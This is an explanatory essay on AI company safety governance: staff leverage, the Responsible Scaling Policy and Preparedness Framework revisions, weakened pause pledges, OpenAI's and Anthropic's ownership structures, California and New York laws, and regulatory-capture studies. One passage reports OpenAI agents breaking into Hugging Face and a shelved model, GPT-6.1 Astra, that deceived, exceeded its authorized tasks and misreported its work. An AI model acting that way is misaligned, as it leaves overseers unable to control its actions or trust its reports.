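Executives also had other reasons to shift. Public hostility to AI was growing, and companies that expected regulation wanted to shape it. The break-in also seems to have affected Altman personally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as calling it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused training afterwards, and he said the industry might have to pace development. Staff pressure and the break-in came within weeks of each other and both favored the shift, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.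 One test would be to compare OpenAI with companies that faced the same public anger but whose researchers were less vocal. If those companies also cut their political spending and backed audit bills, the researchers had less influence than they think.

The day before Curi's report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company that holds dangerous models has good reason to punish leaks, and the dismissals may have had nothing to do with dissent. But Google gave a similar reason for dismissing Mitchell, and colleagues who cannot see the evidence may become more careful about what they say.

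The changes that staff can plausibly take credit for involve political donations and support for bills, which cost OpenAI little compared with delaying a model. The pauses in training and testing after the break-ins cost more, but they were temporary. On 28 August, according to Nolan, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This pattern fits the calculation about growing companies, since a rich company gives way most easily on demands with a small fixed cost.

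### What would end the leverage

The biologists of 1974 lost their influence over genetic engineering once enough other people could do the same work. Belfield expected the supply of AI researchers to grow too, but thought demand might grow as fast. So far it has, at least for the best researchers. AI researchers' shared culture is more fragile than the demand for their work. Researchers who met at the same few conferences could organize quickly, but a workforce several times larger, with many members who joined for the money, may find it harder.

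Both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. This could help staff, because people who can sell their shares can afford to resign. But it will give the companies thousands of new investors who never had the founders' worries.

Staff would lose the most influence if AI could do the research itself. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic already produces 80% of its code with its own tool, Claude Code. At first, automation may give researchers more influence, because someone who directs hundreds of AI agents gets more done and is a bigger loss if they leave. Their leverage will fall when the agents can also choose the experiments and judge the results.

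A hypothetical example shows how far researchers' leverage could fall. Suppose fifty researchers threaten to resign, which would delay the next model by two months. If each month of delay costs the company $500 million, it should accept any demand that costs less than $1 billion. If AI systems could do most of the researchers' work and the delay shrank to a week, that limit would fall to about $115 million. A company that needed only twenty researchers could also choose them for their loyalty.

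The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" fear that automated research will move too fast for anyone to control. It would also make them easier to replace, which would take away their power to object. They addressed their request to a government, whose power to stop a company does not depend on the company needing its labor.

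## Binding and revocable commitments: AI companies' promises, ownership and law

Employees can influence an AI company only while it needs them, so people who worry about AI have also looked for commitments that would last longer. A company can publish a promise, such as a safety policy, but its leaders can withdraw it. It can also build a rule into its ownership, for instance by giving a charity the right to choose its directors. Only the people named in the company's legal documents can then change that rule. A legislature can also pass a law, which the company must obey until lawmakers repeal it or a court strikes it down.

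| Commitment | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Published promise | The company's managers or directors | Nobody outside the company, unless a law makes it keep its word |
| Ownership rule | The people named in the company's legal documents | Those people, some shareholders and sometimes a state attorney general |
| Law | The legislature, a court or, for a state law, Congress | Usually an attorney general or a regulator |

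### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published plan for dangers that its models may not pose yet. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Such a framework works through if-then commitments:

1. The company picks a danger and sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
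2. It tests each new model to see whether it has reached the threshold.
3. If the model has reached it, or the company can't rule that out, the company adds stronger safeguards. These may include filters that block questions about weapons and better security against theft of the model.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or stops training.

The fourth step matters most, because without it a company could go ahead whatever the tests found.

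Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025. It says the policy led it to build better filters for blocking content related to chemical and biological weapons, and notes that some other companies have since built similar ones. Anthropic also says the cost was reasonable, so this was a fairly easy test of its promise.

Managers usually decide whether a model has met the requirements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group. It also reports that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and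 it finds no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic wrote that its original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In 2024 the company restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

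Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this in February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Of the second list, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy's own record of changes shows that Anthropic had loosened smaller requirements before this:

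| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the maximum interval between full tests from three months to six | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its third safety level | Misuse through the product was likelier than theft by staff |
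| February 2026 | Made pausing depend on what competitors do | A company that stopped alone might leave the world less safe |

Anthropic changed the standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to meet it. Each reason is plausible, but a company that revises a rule just before applying it looks as if it is fitting the rule to what it can do. But not every revision loosened the policy. The 2024 version added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and the 2026 version requires a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports for the most capable models and can publish their criticisms.

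The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. The first condition is difficult to verify when companies keep their best models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information. The second condition is not met if even one relevant competitor lacks strong safety measures.

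Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe. It would wait the full six months under the old policy, but under the new one it could resume in less than four, once its lead was no longer significant.

Other companies have made similar changes. In 2023 OpenAI promised to stop developing any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The 2025 version of its framework still requires safeguards while such a model is being developed, but OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any change and to stay more careful than the competitor. Google DeepMind has also made its safeguards partly dependent on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

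The seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The reviewers graded 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns might affect the grades, but anyone can check the conclusion about the pledges by comparing their old and new wording.

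### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed for future models. On this last point, Anthropic cites a report in which RAND says that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

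The most disputed part of Anthropic's argument concerns competitors. Like defenders of working at AI companies, Anthropic reasons that less careful developers would take the lead if it stopped. It adds that careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

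This is a serious argument, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, and it could have kept the pledge until then. The 2024 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, so it had some protection against being left behind. The argument also leaves out the pledge's effect on other companies. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and by its own account the policy partly did. When the company with the best safety grade withdraws a promise, the others have less reason to keep theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes critics asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

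Critics also objected that Anthropic had presented the policy as binding. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. People may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or refrained from criticizing it, because they believed the policy was binding.

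This was standards dilution as defined for organic food, since the requirements became weaker while the policy kept its name. Anthropic was at least open about it. It could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, which would have been harder for outsiders to notice, but it said it had rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy.

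### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI showed later in 2026 that a company can still hold back a model on its own. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest threshold for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It was also rewriting the framework.

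On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was highly deceptive and tended to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

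OpenAI gave up a finished product while its competitors kept selling theirs, which counts against the claim that no company can hold back alone. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back as well as a safety reason. The decision also came two months after the break-in, when a second accident would have been especially damaging. The delay was short, ending in November with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. A harder test would be whether a company held back a model that customers loved but that endangered other people, with a competitor a few weeks behind.

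On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and regulators in aviation and nuclear power already ask for them. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

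These statements are stronger than those OpenAI made a year earlier, but its leaders can still revise them. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about the companies' earlier statements supporting a possible pause. Each would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries all stopped at once, and none specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

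A rule built into a company's ownership is meant to hold even if its managers change their minds. In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a company that could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and its legal duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity.

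The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

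Staff leverage has sometimes helped safety campaigners, but here it worked against a board whose job was to put the mission before profit. Employees may have trusted Altman more than the directors, who explained themselves badly. Employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. A law firm's review later found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model. But it did show that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff and the computers can move to another company.

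In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, objected. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is registered, because they supervise charities in those states. After discussions with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

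OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's framework would allow it.

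The attorneys general also obtained conditions that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety, and that OpenAI tell them in advance about major changes to its governance. These conditions make part of the arrangement binding, since two officials outside the company can object if it tries to drop them. The weak point is that almost the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company when the deal closed. Delaware required only that the foundation have two directors who were not also directors of the company within a year.

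### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders get almost no control.

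The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares and can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees chose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If an amendment still requires such a majority, the founders could block it but would need other shareholders' votes to pass it.

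| Who can remove or change ... | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive? | The company's board | The company's board |
| The directors? | The foundation, which appoints all of them | The trust, for a majority of them |
| The people who choose the directors? | The foundation's own board | The trustees, under the 2023 terms |
| The terms? | OpenAI, after notice to two attorneys general | A large majority of shareholders, under the 2023 terms |

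Anthropic's structure protects it well against investors who want faster profits. It does less to protect the public against the founders, who run the company and hold most of the votes. The trust also has no veto over safety policy. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy "in consultation with" the trust. The trust could replace a majority of the directors, but only if it were willing to start a conflict. The board approved the weaker pledge in February 2026 under this arrangement.

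The trust has also never faced a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023. If trustees appointed directors to stop a lucrative model, they would need enough researchers to stay and enough cloud companies to keep supplying computing power. Anthropic's staff may be more sympathetic to such a decision than OpenAI's were. But once employees can sell their shares on a stock exchange, they will see each day how much money a delay costs them.

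Outsiders can do little to enforce either company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic AI risk. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire independent auditors. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

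Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including one that limited the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted several, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. The objection was reasonable, since a small model can be dangerous in a hospital or a power station. But supporters worried about dangers such as help with biological weapons, which they expected to appear first in the largest models.

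A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The law does not require audits or prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

SB 53 turns some promises into legal duties. A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can avoid a fine by changing a promise it would otherwise break, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

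Companies have also separated their legal obligations from their public promises. Anthropic meets the legal requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. This separation allows a company to keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that a state can enforce, though there is also an innocent explanation, since laws define risk differently and lawyers want precise wording.

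The fine is also small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws probably deter such a company more.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and takes effect in 2027. The bills that OpenAI backed in 2026, on transparency in Illinois and independent audits in California, suggest that states are returning to some of what SB 1047 proposed.

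### Congress, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Congress can also override state laws. In 2025 some members of Congress, with support from large technology companies, tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal any law, but it gives companies some reason to hope that courts will strike them down.

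Both sides then spent money on the elections. Leading the Future, a political group Brockman had helped fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wanted a single set of light national rules and opposed candidates who favoured strict state laws. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

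In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races. The results are therefore weak evidence that money can't buy AI policy, because industry-backed candidates may have lost due to a national swing that had little to do with AI. Transformer also judged that strong federal legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

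### A lawsuit and a proposal

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but it can force a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which no safety framework does. If California wins, other companies may also learn from the judgment what level of care a court expects. The case is still at an early stage.

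That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

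The proposal fits Anthropic's reasons for weakening its own pledge. If a company can't safely stop alone, a law that stops every company at the same point removes the problem, at least within one country. The proposal would also give the government a power that SB 1047 did not, since that bill left the first decision about a model to the company. Supporting such a law in an essay is easy, so a better test of Anthropic's sincerity will be whether it still supports the law once Congress has written the details and the next model is ready.

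### Who gains from safety rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge resembles Stigler's theory that established companies seek rules to keep out new competitors. Many safety campaigners accuse rich AI companies of the opposite, using their influence to weaken the rules. Two studies have looked at how AI companies try to influence policy.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers asked the experts what outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and gave them a list of ways companies might cause those outcomes.

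| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Executives' and engineers' status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One doubted that rules could do much to keep out newcomers when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Another thought companies were not yet trying to use regulation this way because they had not commercialized their products successfully, though they since have. The third, a former congressional staffer, described a large company asking the government to require what it already does, so that its competitors bear the same cost.

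Some experts also thought that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's helped set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 fits this view, since it requires companies to publish a kind of document that companies themselves had invented. Legislators got a rule that companies could follow, but they may have considered fewer alternatives.

Most of the 17 experts interviewed did not think that American policy had already been captured. The counts show which concerns were common among specialists, but the sample is too small to measure how often each channel works. The interviews took place before SB 1047 reached a vote.

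*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered periods around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, spread across 89 of the articles. The most common argument against rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

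Two people read each article separately before agreeing on a final list of mechanisms. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so the categories leave a lot to judgement. The choice of articles also affected the results, as lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of their mechanisms, such as a company's complaint about unfair rules, would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test only if policy also moved away from the public interest as a result.

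The legislative record supports the campaigners' accusation better than Sacks's. If strict safety laws protected the leading companies, we would expect those companies to want them. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and an OpenAI co-founder paid for campaigns against strict state laws. The laws that passed were weaker than the bills the companies had fought. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would do little to keep out small competitors.

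Still, lobbying may not explain all of the weakening. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency, partly because nobody yet knew which safeguards worked. The industry's opposition to SB 1047 is well documented, but its effect on Newsom's decision is not, so the evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

Sacks's charge is also premature, because Congress has not acted on Amodei's proposals. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes allege capture to serve their own interests, and a government that opposes regulation could do the same. But the charge is still worth assessing for each part of the plan. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, since its competitors could catch up while it waited. Outside testing has a large fixed cost, which would be harder on a company with little revenue, although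 an exemption like California's could solve this. The power to block training is the riskiest part. Officials would probably rely on experts from the largest companies to decide what counts as dangerous, and those experts might find a newcomer's methods more alarming than their own.
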